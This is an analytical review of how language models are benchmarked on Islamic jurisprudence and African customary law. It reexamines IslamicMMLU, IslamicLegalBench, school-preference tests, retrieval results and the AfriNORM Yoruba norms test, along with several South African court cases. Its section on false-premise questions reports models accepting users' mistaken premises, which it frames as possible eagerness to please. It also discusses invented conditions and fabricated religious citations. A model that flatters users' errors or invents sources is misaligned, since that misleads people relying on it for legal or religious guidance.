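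The penalty also determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If its chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − penalty × (1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than penalty / (1 + penalty). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure, and with a penalty of 9, more than 90 percent. No single value suits every fiqh question. A mistake about a recommended extra prayer does a worshipper little harm, while a mistake about whether a divorce has taken effect could leave someone in a marriage that their school considers over. A benchmark could instead publish the percentages of right, wrong and declined answers, so that readers can apply their own penalty.

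Models can often do better by looking something up than by declining to answer. When Bhatia and colleagues let a small model, Qwen3-4B, search the Qur'an repeatedly instead of once, its accuracy on IslamicFaithQA rose from 38.9 to 48.9 percent. Of 36 questions it got right with repeated search but not with a single search, it had originally declined 24 and answered 12 incorrectly. But searching the Qur'an alone wouldn't settle the question of funeral prayer in absentia, because the schools disagree about what to infer from the Prophet's example. A model would also need to search the schools' own works.

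### Scores on IslamicMMLU

IslamicMMLU is much larger than FiqhQA and covers newer models. It has 10,013 four-option multiple-choice questions in Arabic: 2,013 on the Qur'an, 4,000 on hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds) and 4,000 on fiqh. Abdelaal and colleagues tested 26 models between December 2025 and March 2026. Accuracy averaged over the three subjects ranged from 39.8 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo to 93.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

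The fiqh questions come from *Jurisprudence According to the Four Schools*, a compendium by the Egyptian scholar al-Jaziri. OpenAI models extracted 2,163 rulings from it and wrote the questions. A professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar University then reviewed 213 of them and approved 207. Two of the three he rejected attributed a ruling to the wrong school.

Many of the questions test whether a model can distinguish between the schools' rulings. One is about the Shafi'i position on performing the five daily prayers in a group. The correct answer is that this is a communal obligation, met if enough people in the community do it. The wrong options include the Maliki view that it is recommended and the Hanbali view that every individual must do it. A model that can recall all three rulings but can't match them to their schools will have to guess.

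A public leaderboard accepts new models. The latest published standings, from May 2026, are in *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the developers of the Islamic question-answering assistant of the same name. They report that their assistant led with 94.2 percent, just ahead of Gemini 3 Flash. The table combines Ansari's score with a selection of the original results.

| Model | Fiqh | Hadith | Qur'an | Overall |
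|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | 87.2 | 95.8 | 99.5 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1 | 93.0 | 99.3 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.9 | 91.7 | 97.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.9 | 87.8 | 94.8 | 89.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.9 | 85.4 | 88.2 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.7 | 90.8 | 94.6 | 86.0 |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 77.4 | 72.9 | 94.4 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.5 | 82.0 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
| Jais-2-70B | 64.4 | 77.8 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
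| ALLaM 7B | 64.5 | 70.9 | 43.2 | 59.5 |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released stronger models since, so the top of the table is out of date. Kadous and colleagues themselves warn against drawing strong conclusions from so small a lead. Ansari runs on a Gemini model and can search the Qur'an, hadith collections and a fiqh encyclopedia of about 18,000 pages, while most of the other entries answered from memory. Its advantage came from hadith, and on fiqh it scored below two Gemini models that had no encyclopedia.

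The overall score is a poor guide to performance on fiqh, which makes up only a third of it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same overall score, but Opus scored 12 points lower on fiqh. Abdelaal and colleagues attribute this gap to Opus having difficulty with comparative reasoning, but Opus also scored well below Sonnet on questions about each individual school, so its weakness isn't specific to comparisons. The test cut replies off after ten tokens and marked anything other than a letter as wrong, so a model that began with an explanation would have lost marks even if it knew the answer. The share of unusable replies would show whether that happened to Opus.

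### Which school a model picks

When a user doesn't mention a school, the model has to choose one, describe several or ask the user which one they mean. Abdelaal and colleagues wrote 800 questions to find out which school a model favours. Each question asks for a ruling without naming a school, and each of the four options is the correct ruling of a different school. No answer counts as wrong, and these questions don't affect the accuracy scores. A model with no preference should choose each school's ruling about 200 times.

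The researchers measured the departure from an even split with a chi-squared statistic:

χ² = the sum, over the four schools, of (times chosen − 200)² / 200

Gemini 3 Flash split its choices almost perfectly evenly among the schools (χ² = 0.32). GPT-5.1 favoured the Hanbali school, choosing it 35.6 percent of the time, while the Arabic-centred models leaned towards the Hanafi school, at 32 to 33 percent. Because some of the 26 models would look biased by chance alone, Abdelaal and colleagues also applied a stricter threshold, and report that only Claude Opus 4.5 still exceeded it (χ² = 16.06).

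These figures are inconsistent. If GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling in 35.6 percent of 800 questions, it did so about 285 times. That school alone would add (285 − 200)² / 200 = 36 to its χ², more than twice the whole χ² for Claude. GPT-5.1 would have passed the stricter threshold easily, and so would the Arabic-centred models. The published percentages and the significance results could both be right only if the percentages came from far fewer answers, no more than about 250 in GPT-5.1's case. Until the counts for each model are available, the claim that most models have no significant preference is unreliable.

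The Hanafi school is strongest in Turkey, Central Asia and South Asia. In the Gulf, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are mainly Hanbali, and the Maliki school has a long history in the Emirates and Kuwait. Abdelaal and colleagues therefore rely on a mistaken premise when they suggest that the Arabic-centred models lean Hanafi because that school predominates in the Gulf.

The options themselves raise a further difficulty. In one question, a previously married woman wants to marry without a guardian, the male relative who traditionally concludes the contract for a bride. The options are:

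- The marriage is valid, and the guardian may only object (Hanafi).
- It is invalid, because a guardian is required (Maliki).
- It is invalid, because the guardian is a pillar of the contract (Shafi'i).
- It is void without a guardian (Hanbali).

Three of the four options tell the woman that the marriage is invalid. A model that treats such a marriage as invalid has to choose among them by their wording, so its choice shows little about which school it favors. If it chose the three equally often, it would look unbiased between those schools, even though every answer told her the marriage was invalid. Grouping the options by practical outcome would show more clearly what users would hear.

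The instructions also require the model to choose "the correct answer" and reply with only a letter, so it can't point out that the schools disagree. Wang and Suresh found that models applied American law far more often when they had to give a single answer, and the same constraint may exaggerate preferences between schools. Kadous and colleagues report that Ansari leans towards the Shafi'i school on these questions, but the format prevented it from following its standing instructions, which are to present the main positions without declaring one definitively correct. Adding a fifth option, "it depends on the school", would show which models recognise the disagreement.

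Models' preferences may also change with the language of the question, which IslamicMMLU can't measure because it is entirely in Arabic. *SectEval* (Maheshwari, Gajkeshwar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 88 questions on which Sunni and Shia Muslims differ, and found that the models' preferences were inconsistent between English and Hindi. IslamicMMLU doesn't cover Shia schools yet, and *IslamicMMLU Leaderboard* (Magdy, 2026) invites others to help add them.

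Across the 26 models, those with higher accuracy tended to divide their choices more evenly between schools (a correlation of −0.38 between accuracy and bias). Abdelaal and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models may be fairer, but an even split doesn't meet a user's needs. A Maliki who asked such a model 20 questions would get the Maliki ruling about five times and other schools' rulings the rest of the time, with no warning when the school changed. A model that consistently followed one school, and named it, would have a worse bias score but be easier to use safely.

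State law decides some questions. Egyptian courts follow Hanafi opinion when no legislation applies, so a woman there who wants to marry without a guardian would need the Hanafi answer even if she is a Shafi'i. In Morocco, where the Maliki school predominates, the 2004 Family Code lets an adult woman conclude her own marriage. An answer giving the traditional Maliki ruling would be correct about the school but would mislead her about whether she can legally marry without a guardian.

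## Reasoning from classical works of Islamic law

A model that can recall every school's rulings may still struggle with a question that no classical jurist considered, such as whether someone may sell a car before buying it from a dealership. A jurist today answers such a question by asking why an older ruling exists and whether the same reason applies to the new case. The broadest test of this kind of reasoning is *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates nine models on questions based on classical and modern works from seven schools.

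### The reason behind a ruling

The *'illah*, or legal reason, is the feature of a case that makes a ruling apply. Jurists use *qiyas*, or analogy, to extend the ruling to new cases with the same feature. For example, they extend the ban on wine to other intoxicating drinks because the *'illah* of the ban is that wine intoxicates.

Jurists can agree on a ruling and still disagree about its 'illah, the reason behind it. The Prophet forbade swapping wheat for a larger amount of wheat, and applied the same rule to barley, dates, salt, gold and silver. In Hanafi law, the reason is that people sell these goods by weight or volume. In Shafi'i law, it is that the first four are food and the last two are money. Hanafi law therefore forbids swapping ten kilos of good iron for twelve kilos of scrap, because people sell iron by weight, while Shafi'i law allows it, because iron is neither food nor money.

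One classical method for finding the 'illah is to list the features that could explain a ruling and eliminate the ones that don't. Abdelwahab (2026), in *Computational Extraction of Legal Causes via al-Sabr wa al-Taqsim*, turns a version of this method into an algorithm. One of the examples is the rule that Muslims, who normally wash before prayer, may sometimes use clean dust instead. Abdelwahab describes the rule with five yes-or-no facts, which have 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Jurists first decide whether each combination permits dust. The algorithm then finds the smallest sets of facts that always lead to permission:

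- The person needs to wash, the time for prayer has begun, clean dust is available, and there is no water.
- The person needs to wash, the time for prayer has begun, clean dust is available, and the person has a valid excuse, such as illness.

The three facts that appear in both sets are conditions of the ruling. The lack of water and the excuse are candidates for the 'illah, but a jurist still has to judge whether they are the real reason for the ruling. The method works only where a school's rules settle every combination in advance.

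Even a sound analogy gives only a default answer, which a competing consideration can override. The schools also differ in how readily they use analogy. *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law* (Omran, Hassan and Hassan, 2026) explains that Hanafi jurists sometimes prefer analogy to an uncorroborated report about the Prophet, while Hanbali jurists use it only when no text gives guidance.

Jurists also reason from maxims, general principles that sum up many rulings. One maxim, Article 3 of the Majalla, the Ottoman civil code of 1869 to 1876, is that the parties' intentions matter more than their words in a contract. For example, a homeowner might "sell" a house for cash but keep the right to take it back by returning the money. The parties call this a sale, but they intend the house to be security for a loan, so the law treats it as a pledge.

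### Selling a car before buying it

In one of Elmahjub and colleagues' questions, a person sells a specific car that they plan to buy from a dealership next week. The reference answer reasons as follows:

- The existing rule is that people may not sell what they don't possess.
- Its reason is to prevent *gharar*, or excessive uncertainty, because the seller might be unable to deliver.
- In the new case, delivery depends on a purchase that the seller hasn't made yet, so the same uncertainty exists.
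- The sale is therefore invalid. The seller must first take possession of the car and then make a new contract with the buyer.

This question tests only part of qiyas because it includes the rule to apply. The model doesn't have to identify the relevant older ruling or choose between competing accounts of the reason for that ruling. Its training data may also include the answer, since the rule is a common topic in writing about Islamic finance.

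Changing one fact would make the question harder. Islamic law makes an exception for *salam* contracts, in which the buyer pays in full in advance for goods of an agreed description to be delivered later. If the buyer paid in full for any new car of a certain model, with delivery in June, the contract might qualify. A language model that had only memorised the ban would classify this sale as invalid too.

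### Thirteen kinds of question

Elmahjub and colleagues started from 38 works, written between the eighth century and the present, though their published list has 37. The works come from the four Sunni schools, the small Zahiri school and two Shi'i schools, the Twelver and the Zaydi. An expert in Islamic law read them and wrote 271 questions with answers, which the team turned into 718 test questions of 13 types, all in English. The team favoured texts that people discuss less online, to reduce the chance that models had memorised the material. The published tables don't give scores by school, so readers can't tell whether the models know Zaydi law, for example, as well as Hanafi law.

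The next table gives the percentage of answers that a model judge marked fully correct for three of the nine models. Each prompt included worked examples. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models than those in the table.

| Task | Questions | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a book's school | 49 | 91.8 | 89.8 | 26.5 |
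| Name its author | 48 | 83.3 | 89.6 | 20.8 |
| Name its century | 49 | 81.6 | 87.8 | 22.4 |
| Say whether it covers a topic | 267 | 93.6 | 90.6 | 97.8 |
| Attribute opinions to jurists | 83 | 47.0 | 34.9 | 19.3 |
| State a rule or maxim | 13 | 61.5 | 53.8 | 15.4 |
| List exact conditions | 34 | 47.1 | 38.2 | 8.8 |
| Distinguish similar rules | 21 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Explain what a code provides | 57 | 57.9 | 56.1 | 19.3 |
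| Explain a rule's reason | 63 | 77.8 | 74.6 | 34.9 |
| Apply a rule to a new case | 12 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 50.0 |
| Compare legal positions | 5 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| Connect a case to a maxim | 17 | 70.6 | 76.5 | 52.9 |

More than half the questions (413 of 718) are in the first four rows, which test knowledge of books more than knowledge of law. A model can identify al-Quduri as an eleventh-century Hanafi without being able to state any of his rulings.

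The fourth task seems especially easy to pass without knowing the book. A model must say, for instance, whether al-Quduri's manual covers a buyer's right to cancel because of a defect. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, scored higher on this task than GPT-5, although it could rarely list a contract's conditions. The topics appear to come from the questions the expert drew from the same books, so the right answer is probably almost always "yes", and a program that always gave that answer might do as well as Llama.

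### Three ways to average the scores

GPT-5 had the highest published score, 67.65 percent. This is the average of its 13 task scores:

published score = (1/13) × the sum of the 13 task scores

All tasks count equally toward the overall score, so each of the five questions comparing legal positions has as much weight as 53 of the yes-or-no questions about topics. If every question counts equally, GPT-5 scores 77.0 percent (553 of 718 correct), but the easy yes-or-no task dominates the result. Leaving out the first four tasks gives a better idea of how well the models know the law. The table compares all three scores, and the last two are calculated from the published results.

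| Model | Published score | All 718 questions | The 305 questions outside the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.65 | 77.0 | 58.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.63 | 74.1 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.79 | 73.8 | 51.1 |
| Grok-4 | 61.69 | 71.3 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.21 | 66.9 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 48.87 | 63.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.78 | 63.2 | 35.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.72 | 48.3 | 31.1 |
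| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.96 | 51.3 | 23.9 |

The top models rank in the same order when only the questions mainly about law are counted, but their scores change a good deal. GPT-5 answered about three-quarters of all the questions correctly, but under three-fifths of those mainly about law.

The choice of average also affects whether worked examples seem to help. GPT-5's published score rose by 2.2 points when the prompt included examples. In the five-question task, GPT-5 answered three questions correctly instead of one, which alone added 3.1 points to the average. Without those two extra answers, its score would have fallen slightly. Across all questions, GPT-5 got 26 more right with examples, but 21 of those were in the yes-or-no task.

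On the 305 questions that are mainly about law, it got 177 right without examples and 178 with them. Claude fell from 164 to 160, Gemini from 166 to 156 and Grok-4 from 170 to 154. This supports Elmahjub and colleagues' view that a few examples can't supply legal knowledge that a model lacks. The three declines may have a simpler cause, such as models copying the examples' brevity and omitting details that the reference answer required.

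### Explaining reasons and listing conditions

GPT-5 correctly explained the reason for a rule in 49 of 63 questions but listed the exact conditions in only 16 of 34. It also answered fewer than half the questions correctly about which other jurists a book cites and what those jurists thought. The expert rated explaining reasons as harder than listing conditions, so Elmahjub and colleagues call the weak results on tasks of medium difficulty a "Mid-Complexity Failure Zone". They argue that models can discuss familiar principles fluently but invent details when they haven't learned the text.

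Their main example uses two questions about al-Quduri's manual. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to list the conditions that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, set for a salam contract. The reference answer has six:

- the type of goods
- their variety
- their description
- their quantity
- the delivery date
- the amount of the price

The reference answer adds that the seller must receive the price before the parties separate. Claude's answer included some of this, but it also listed the availability of the goods and the place of delivery as conditions. The judge marked the answer partially correct, and Elmahjub and colleagues treat those two conditions as invented.

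In the second question, Claude had to explain why people generally may not sell one debt for another. It gave several reasons, including uncertainty and the risk of a disguised interest payment, and got full marks.

Claude wasn't penalised for giving more reasons for the debt rule than the reference answer did, but it was penalised for adding two conditions on the other question. Some of the gap between the tasks may therefore come from how easily an answer can match the reference.

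The two "invented" conditions also need checking. Hanafi manuals commonly require that the goods be available on the market and that the parties name the place of delivery if the goods are expensive to transport. Claude may have misreported the wording on that page but stated Hanafi law correctly. A jurist would need to compare the reference answer with the book to settle this.

For most of the legal questions, the prompt gave the book's title, author, school, period and page number, but not the text of the page, and the models couldn't look it up. A question about "the conditions on page 88" tests recall of a particular text, which jurists would normally look up. Poor recall is still a problem if a model gives made-up conditions to a user who is drafting a contract.

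There is much less evidence on reasoning by analogy. Only 12 questions cover new cases, so each is worth more than eight percentage points. Without examples, GPT-5 got nine right and Claude got ten. With examples, GPT-5 got six and Claude got seven. These results can't show which model reasons better by analogy.

IslamicMMLU has far more questions, though they are multiple choice. Some require a model to combine several facts about fiqh, such as the different consequences of omitting an essential part of an act and breaking one of its conditions. Abdelaal and colleagues report that leading models scored 87.2 percent on these questions and the baseline scored 41.1 percent. So leading models can often combine rules when the right answer is among the options, which is less demanding than writing out a full list of conditions.

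### Questions with a false premise

People sometimes ask questions based on a mistaken assumption, which a scholar would correct before answering. Elmahjub and colleagues included 51 questions of this kind. Forty-five attribute a book to the wrong school, author or period, and six change a legal requirement.

In one question, the model must list the eight conditions for a salam contract that al-Quduri supposedly reports from Abu Hanifa. Llama 4 Maverick listed eight, including that the seller must be able to deliver the goods, but according to the reference answer it should have said that there were six. Another question is based on the false premise that a marriage needs four male witnesses, and the model must explain what happens if only three attend. According to the reference answer, the witnesses must be two men, or one man and two women. A couple who believed the false premise could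 wrongly conclude that their marriage was invalid.

The table shows how many of the 51 false premises each model accepted.

| Model | Without examples | With examples | With examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 13 | 25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23 | 21 | 41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20 | 24 | 47 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26 | 31 | 61 |
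| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 37 | 73 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41 | 44 | 86 |

Five models accepted more than 40 percent of users' mistakes when given worked examples, though Elmahjub and colleagues write that six did. They also conclude that worked examples make models more likely to accept a user's mistake, but the evidence for this is weak. Acceptances rose from 171 to 187 out of 459, but three models accepted fewer with examples and one accepted the same number.

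The differences between models are much larger, but they may reflect ignorance rather than a tendency to please the user. A model can reject the claim that a book is Maliki only if it knows that the book is Hanafi. Llama 3.1 8B named the right school for few of the books, so it probably lacked the knowledge to object. Researchers could separate the two causes by first asking each model for the book's school, then counting only the false premises about books whose school it named correctly.

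Models that accepted more false premises also had lower overall scores (a correlation of −0.87). Part of this correlation arises because the 51 questions also count towards the scores for naming schools, authors and periods and for listing conditions.

### Training on more texts, or looking them up

Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that developers need to train models on large collections of Islamic legal texts. In their tests, models lacked knowledge of Islamic law, and worked examples didn't supply it. But they didn't test retrieval, which could supply the missing text when a user asks a question. They list retrieval as their next step and expect that it won't be enough by itself, because a model that knows little about fiqh may search for the wrong thing or fail to notice that a ruling is a minority view.

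Bhatia and colleagues' full results from searching the Qur'an suggest that retrieval can help even a model with little knowledge. A single search adds the five closest verses to the prompt, while repeated search also lets the model read particular verses and revise its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on IslamicFaithQA, averaged over Arabic and English.

| Model | No search | One search | Repeated search |
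|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, further trained | 30.8 | 38.9 | 48.9 |
| Fanar-1-9B, further trained | 38.2 | 41.2 | not reported |
| ALLaM 7B, further trained | 39.6 | 40.8 | not reported |
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.7 | 51.5 | 57.3 |

Qwen3-4B scored 21.9 percent before Bhatia and colleagues trained it further on Islamic questions and answers. That training added 9 points, and repeated search added another 18. The model that started with the least knowledge gained the most from searching, though it also had the most room to improve.

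On a question about when the time for the dawn prayer begins, Qwen wrongly answered sunrise with a single search. With repeated search, it cited a verse about fasting and correctly answered true dawn, which comes earlier. Repeated search took about 3.5 seconds per question instead of 0.5 and used three times as much text.

Searching the Qur'an wouldn't fix most of the errors models make on IslamicLegalBench, because the Qur'an doesn't list Abu Hanifa's conditions for a salam contract or record his students' disagreements with him.

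The assistant in *Fanar-Sadiq* can also retrieve fiqh documents. On 2,000 fatwa-style questions, mostly about jurisprudence and finance, the system scored 65.1 percent, compared with 44.5 for Fanar-2-27B alone, 63.6 for GPT-5 and 67.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. The 20-point gain over Fanar alone can't all be credited to retrieval, because the system also sends different kinds of question to different tools and checks its citations. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes a fiqh tool that uses a collection of more than two million documents and instructs the model to keep rulings separate from the evidence for them.

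A model can find the right text and still give a wrong answer. *FARSIQA* (2025) analyzes errors by another Islamic question-answering system and attributes 54.9 percent of them to the stage at which the model writes its answer, including some faulty inferences. This supports Elmahjub and colleagues' point that a model needs some ability of its own, but it doesn't show that more training on legal texts is the best way to provide it.

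A direct test would run IslamicLegalBench three times, once with only the page number, once with the page itself and once with a search tool. Adding the statute to the prompt was enough for almost full marks on the questions about Emirati law. If scores for listing conditions rose similarly when the page was provided, the models' failure to remember the text would explain most of the errors. If scores stayed low, either the models would be misreading the text or the reference answers would be wrong. Comparing scores with the page and with the search tool would show how many errors came from failed searches.

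### Invented quotations

An answer can give the right ruling but cite a verse or hadith that doesn't exist. Kadous and colleagues argue that the exact wording and attribution of religious sources matter as much as their general meaning, because an invented hadith creates false religious authority.

In *IslamicEval 2025*, Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) describe a competition they organised on this problem, with 13 teams in the final phase. One task was to find and correct errors in verses and hadiths quoted by language models. The other was to answer questions by retrieving passages from the Qur'an and hadith collections. The first task measures how well a system catches misquotations, not how often an ordinary chatbot produces them.

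Because the Qur'an has a fixed text, a program can check a quoted verse fairly easily by comparing it word by word. A hadith may exist in several versions and collections, so a small difference in wording doesn't prove that a model invented it. A word-by-word comparison also wouldn't detect an exact quotation that has nothing to do with the ruling it is supposed to support.

### Which failures researchers have measured

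*Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes six types of failure. Each type links a concept from classical Islamic jurisprudence (fiqh) to a known weakness of machine learning and has criteria for testing it. The paper highlights four features of fiqh that make it a useful test of AI: chains of transmission, schools of law, grades of certainty and recognised scholarly authority. Existing benchmarks cover these features unevenly.

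Evaluations have focused most on schools of law. FiqhQA and IslamicMMLU both test whether a model gives the ruling of the school named in the question. IslamicLegalBench covers scholarly authority by testing whether a model can identify which jurists a book cites and what they held, but it does not test whether the model can identify how much weight each opinion carries.

Chains of transmission are the lists of people who passed on a report about the Prophet, and scholars use them to judge whether the report is authentic. IslamicEval tests whether systems can detect errors in quotations, which doesn't show whether a model can tell a reliable chain from a weak one.

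The largest gap in testing seems to be grades of certainty. Jurists distinguish evidence that is certain in both its transmission and its meaning from evidence that leaves room for interpretation. Omran and colleagues say that models can't make this distinction unless the text spells it out, but their study reviews earlier work and doesn't test the claim. The abstention tests check something related, whether a model admits that it doesn't know a ruling, but a model can be sure what the Hanafi ruling is and still fail to say that it rests on disputed evidence.

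Researchers could give models pairs of rulings, one based on an explicit verse and the other on an ambiguous report, and ask which one jurists may legitimately dispute. They could then ask for ordinary advice on the same subjects and check whether the models mention the difference without being asked.

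## Customary law and unwritten norms

Researchers can check a model's answer about al-Quduri's conditions for a salam contract in his manual, but much customary law has no such manual. People learn the rules by living under them, neighbouring communities follow different ones, and a rule can change without anyone writing it down. Before researchers can test a model on customary law, they have to establish the right answer, which even courts find hard.

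### When a habit becomes law

A custom counts as law only if the people who follow it also regard it as binding. One sign of this is that they criticise anyone who departs from it. Most families in a village may eat at sunset, but that is only a habit, and a family that eats later has broken no rule. An outsider can see what people do but has to ask them whether they feel bound to do it.

South African courts have differed in how strictly they separate cultural practice from customary law. Two cases from 1998 concerned *lobolo*, the payment that a groom's family makes to the bride's. In *Hlophe v Mahlalela*, the court considered whether an unpaid balance affected the custody of a child. It discounted the evidence of a Swazi chief's daughter because it found that she didn't separate cultural practice from law. In *Mabena v Letsoalo*, the bride's mother, rather than her father, had negotiated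 the lobolo. The wife testified that her family did it that way and that customs vary from person to person. That sounds more like a family habit than a binding rule, but the court accepted the marriage as valid. Osman (2016) notes in *Ascertainment of Customary Law* that critics saw little evidence that the community had adopted the practice.

A customary rule can also be binding when it is new. *Case Law as an Authoritative Source of Customary Law* (Rautenbach, 2019) describes *Shilubana v Nwamitwa*, in which a community wanted a woman as its traditional leader although its rule favoured men. South Africa's Constitutional Court accepted the change, holding that judges should consider past practice but also respect a community's right to develop its own law. A reference answer based only on an accurate record of past practice may therefore be wrong.

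### The written rule and the rule people follow

South African lawyers distinguish "official" customary law, the version in statutes, judgments and textbooks, from "living" customary law, the rules people follow. The two can differ greatly, as the Constitutional Court found in the inheritance case *Bhe v Magistrate, Khayelitsha* (2004).

Under the official rule, the eldest son inherited and women didn't. The rule arose in a setting where the heir also had to support the whole family. By 2004 many heirs took the property without supporting the family, and some evicted the widow. Families had begun to adapt, and the court cited a law reform report which found that widows often took over their husbands' land and that the youngest son might be replacing the eldest as heir. But statutes, textbooks and earlier judgments had fixed the old rule in writing, and magistrates kept applying it. The court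 called official customary law "a poor reflection, if not a distortion" of true customary law.

The judges found the official rule unconstitutional, but they had too little evidence of the living rule to adopt it instead. They applied a modified version of the general inheritance statute, under which spouses and children share the estate, and left families free to agree on a different division.

A question about who inherits a homestead could therefore have several answers. According to an old textbook, the eldest son inherits it. Under local practice the widow may keep it, and a court would divide the estate between her and the children. A widow whose stepson wants her out of the house needs to know how a court would rule. A model that has learned customary law mainly from older books could tell her that her stepson is entitled to the house.

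Researchers can collect the kind of evidence that the court lacked. In *Reflection on Bhe v Magistrate Khayelitsha*, Himonga (2017) compares later field research on living customary law with Justice Ngcobo's separate judgment and finds major areas of agreement. Ngcobo had wanted to adapt the customary rule instead of replacing it.

### Ten judges and one Tsonga rule

The answer can stay in dispute even when there is evidence. In *MM v MN and Another* (2013), the Constitutional Court of South Africa considered the case of a man who married under Tsonga customary law in 1984. After he died in 2009, a second woman said he had married her in January 2008. The first wife argued that the second marriage was invalid because she hadn't consented to it.

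The court asked for evidence of Tsonga custom and received statements from traditional leaders, people in polygamous marriages and academic experts. Some said the first wife had to consent, and others said her husband only had to tell her. The majority saw "nuance and accommodation" in these differences where others might see contradiction. Osman points out that only one of the nine statements the majority discussed came from a woman, and that it never considered whether the nine represented the community.

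All ten judges in *Mayelane v Ngwenyama and Another (Women's Legal Centre Trust as Amicus Curiae)* (2013) held that the husband's second marriage was invalid, but they disagreed about the rule. According to the South African Government's official summary, six judges found that Tsonga law required him to inform his first wife, which he hadn't done. The other four thought the evidence already showed that her consent was required. The majority then changed the rule so that any future Tsonga marriage of this kind needs the first wife's consent.

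A benchmark built on this case would look reliable or unreliable depending on which questions it included. All ten judges agreed on whether the second marriage was valid, but they split six to four on whether the first wife had to consent. The correct legal answer to the consent question also changed on 30 May 2013, the date of the judgment. The new requirement also rests on the constitutional rights to dignity and equality, so it isn't evidence of what Tsonga husbands now do.

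Rautenbach has more faith in judgments as a record of living custom. She argues that they build up this record piecemeal and bind everyone until a later court or parliament changes them. Her evidence is that people living under customary law keep bringing their disputes to the courts, which had published about 150 judgments on the subject since 1996. Later judges treat such rulings as authority. *The Factual Matrix*, from familylaws.co.za, describes a High Court case between two women who each claimed to be the same man's widow, in which the judge relied heavily on the 2013 decision.

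Court judgments are good evidence of what courts will do, but much weaker evidence of what communities accept. A person may sue because a court can enforce its orders, whatever the neighbours think of the rule. Rautenbach concedes that only fieldwork could show whether communities regard the judgments as binding, and that people who can afford to sue may end up shaping the law for everyone else. She also cites a 1944 judgment that described the written record of Pondo custom as merely "what someone at some time said the custom was". A judgment can therefore supply the reference answer to a question about what a court would order, but not to one about what villagers expect.

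### Sixty-five Yoruba scenarios

The closest published test covers social norms, not law. Gali, Belay and colleagues (2026), in *AfriNORM*, wrote 65 multiple-choice questions about the Yoruba, a people who live mainly in south-western Nigeria, and asked each one in English and in Yoruba. In one scenario, Ade is sitting down when an elder walks in and doesn't greet him. The model has to say what Ade should do. Each question has three options:

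- The local norm is the correct answer. Ade must greet the elder at once, because a junior always greets a senior first.
- The culture-neutral answer is that Ade may wait, because greetings go both ways. To produce these answers, the researchers removed the cultural cues from a question and put it to a model such as ChatGPT.
- The false local norm is that Ade may not speak until the elder acknowledges him. The researchers made these options by mixing details from related situations with invented ones.

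Ade would offend the elder by staying silent, but nobody could take him to court for it. A few of the 11 categories, such as oaths and traditional ways of settling disputes, are closer to law. But the test has only about six questions per category on average, too few to show much about any one category.

Gali and colleagues report accuracy and two bias scores. The Universal Commonsense Bias Score (UCBS) measures how often a model picks the culture-neutral answer, and the Distractor Bias Score (DBS) how often it picks the false local norm:

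UCBS = 100 × culture-neutral answers chosen / all answers

DBS = 100 × false local norms chosen / all answers

If a model answers every question, its accuracy and the two scores add up to 100. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of questions. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

| Model | Language | Local norm (correct) | Culture-neutral | False local norm |
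|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | English | 64 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | Yoruba | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 62 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yoruba | 58 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 55 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yoruba | 34 | 6 | 25 |

Llama's English row adds up to 64, so one of its answers seems to be missing.

### Do models fall back on general assumptions?

Llama's accuracy fell from 85.9 percent in English to 52.3 percent in Yoruba, and almost all the extra errors were false local norms, which it chose three times in English and 25 times in Yoruba (38.5 percent). It chose the culture-neutral answer six times in each language (9.2 percent). Models' cultural mistakes are often explained as falling back on general, mostly Western assumptions when the model doesn't know the local rule, but that would have produced more culture-neutral answers in Yoruba. Gali and colleagues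 conclude that the drop comes from confusion about the culture and not from a bias towards general answers.

The counts rule out the simple version of the fallback explanation for Llama. If it had chosen at random between the two wrong options in Yoruba, a split this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand tries. Its main difficulty may have been reading Yoruba rather than "confusion about the culture", since it answered 55 of the same questions correctly in English and so could evidently recall or infer most of the norms.

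Guessing among three options would score about 33 percent, so Llama's 52.3 percent is further above chance than the researchers suggest when they call it "barely above random chance". Their description fits better if the neutral options are left out. On the 59 Yoruba questions where Llama didn't choose the neutral option, it chose the true norm 34 times and the false one 25 times, a split that could easily occur by chance. Llama may have done little more than pick answers that sounded like Yoruba rules.

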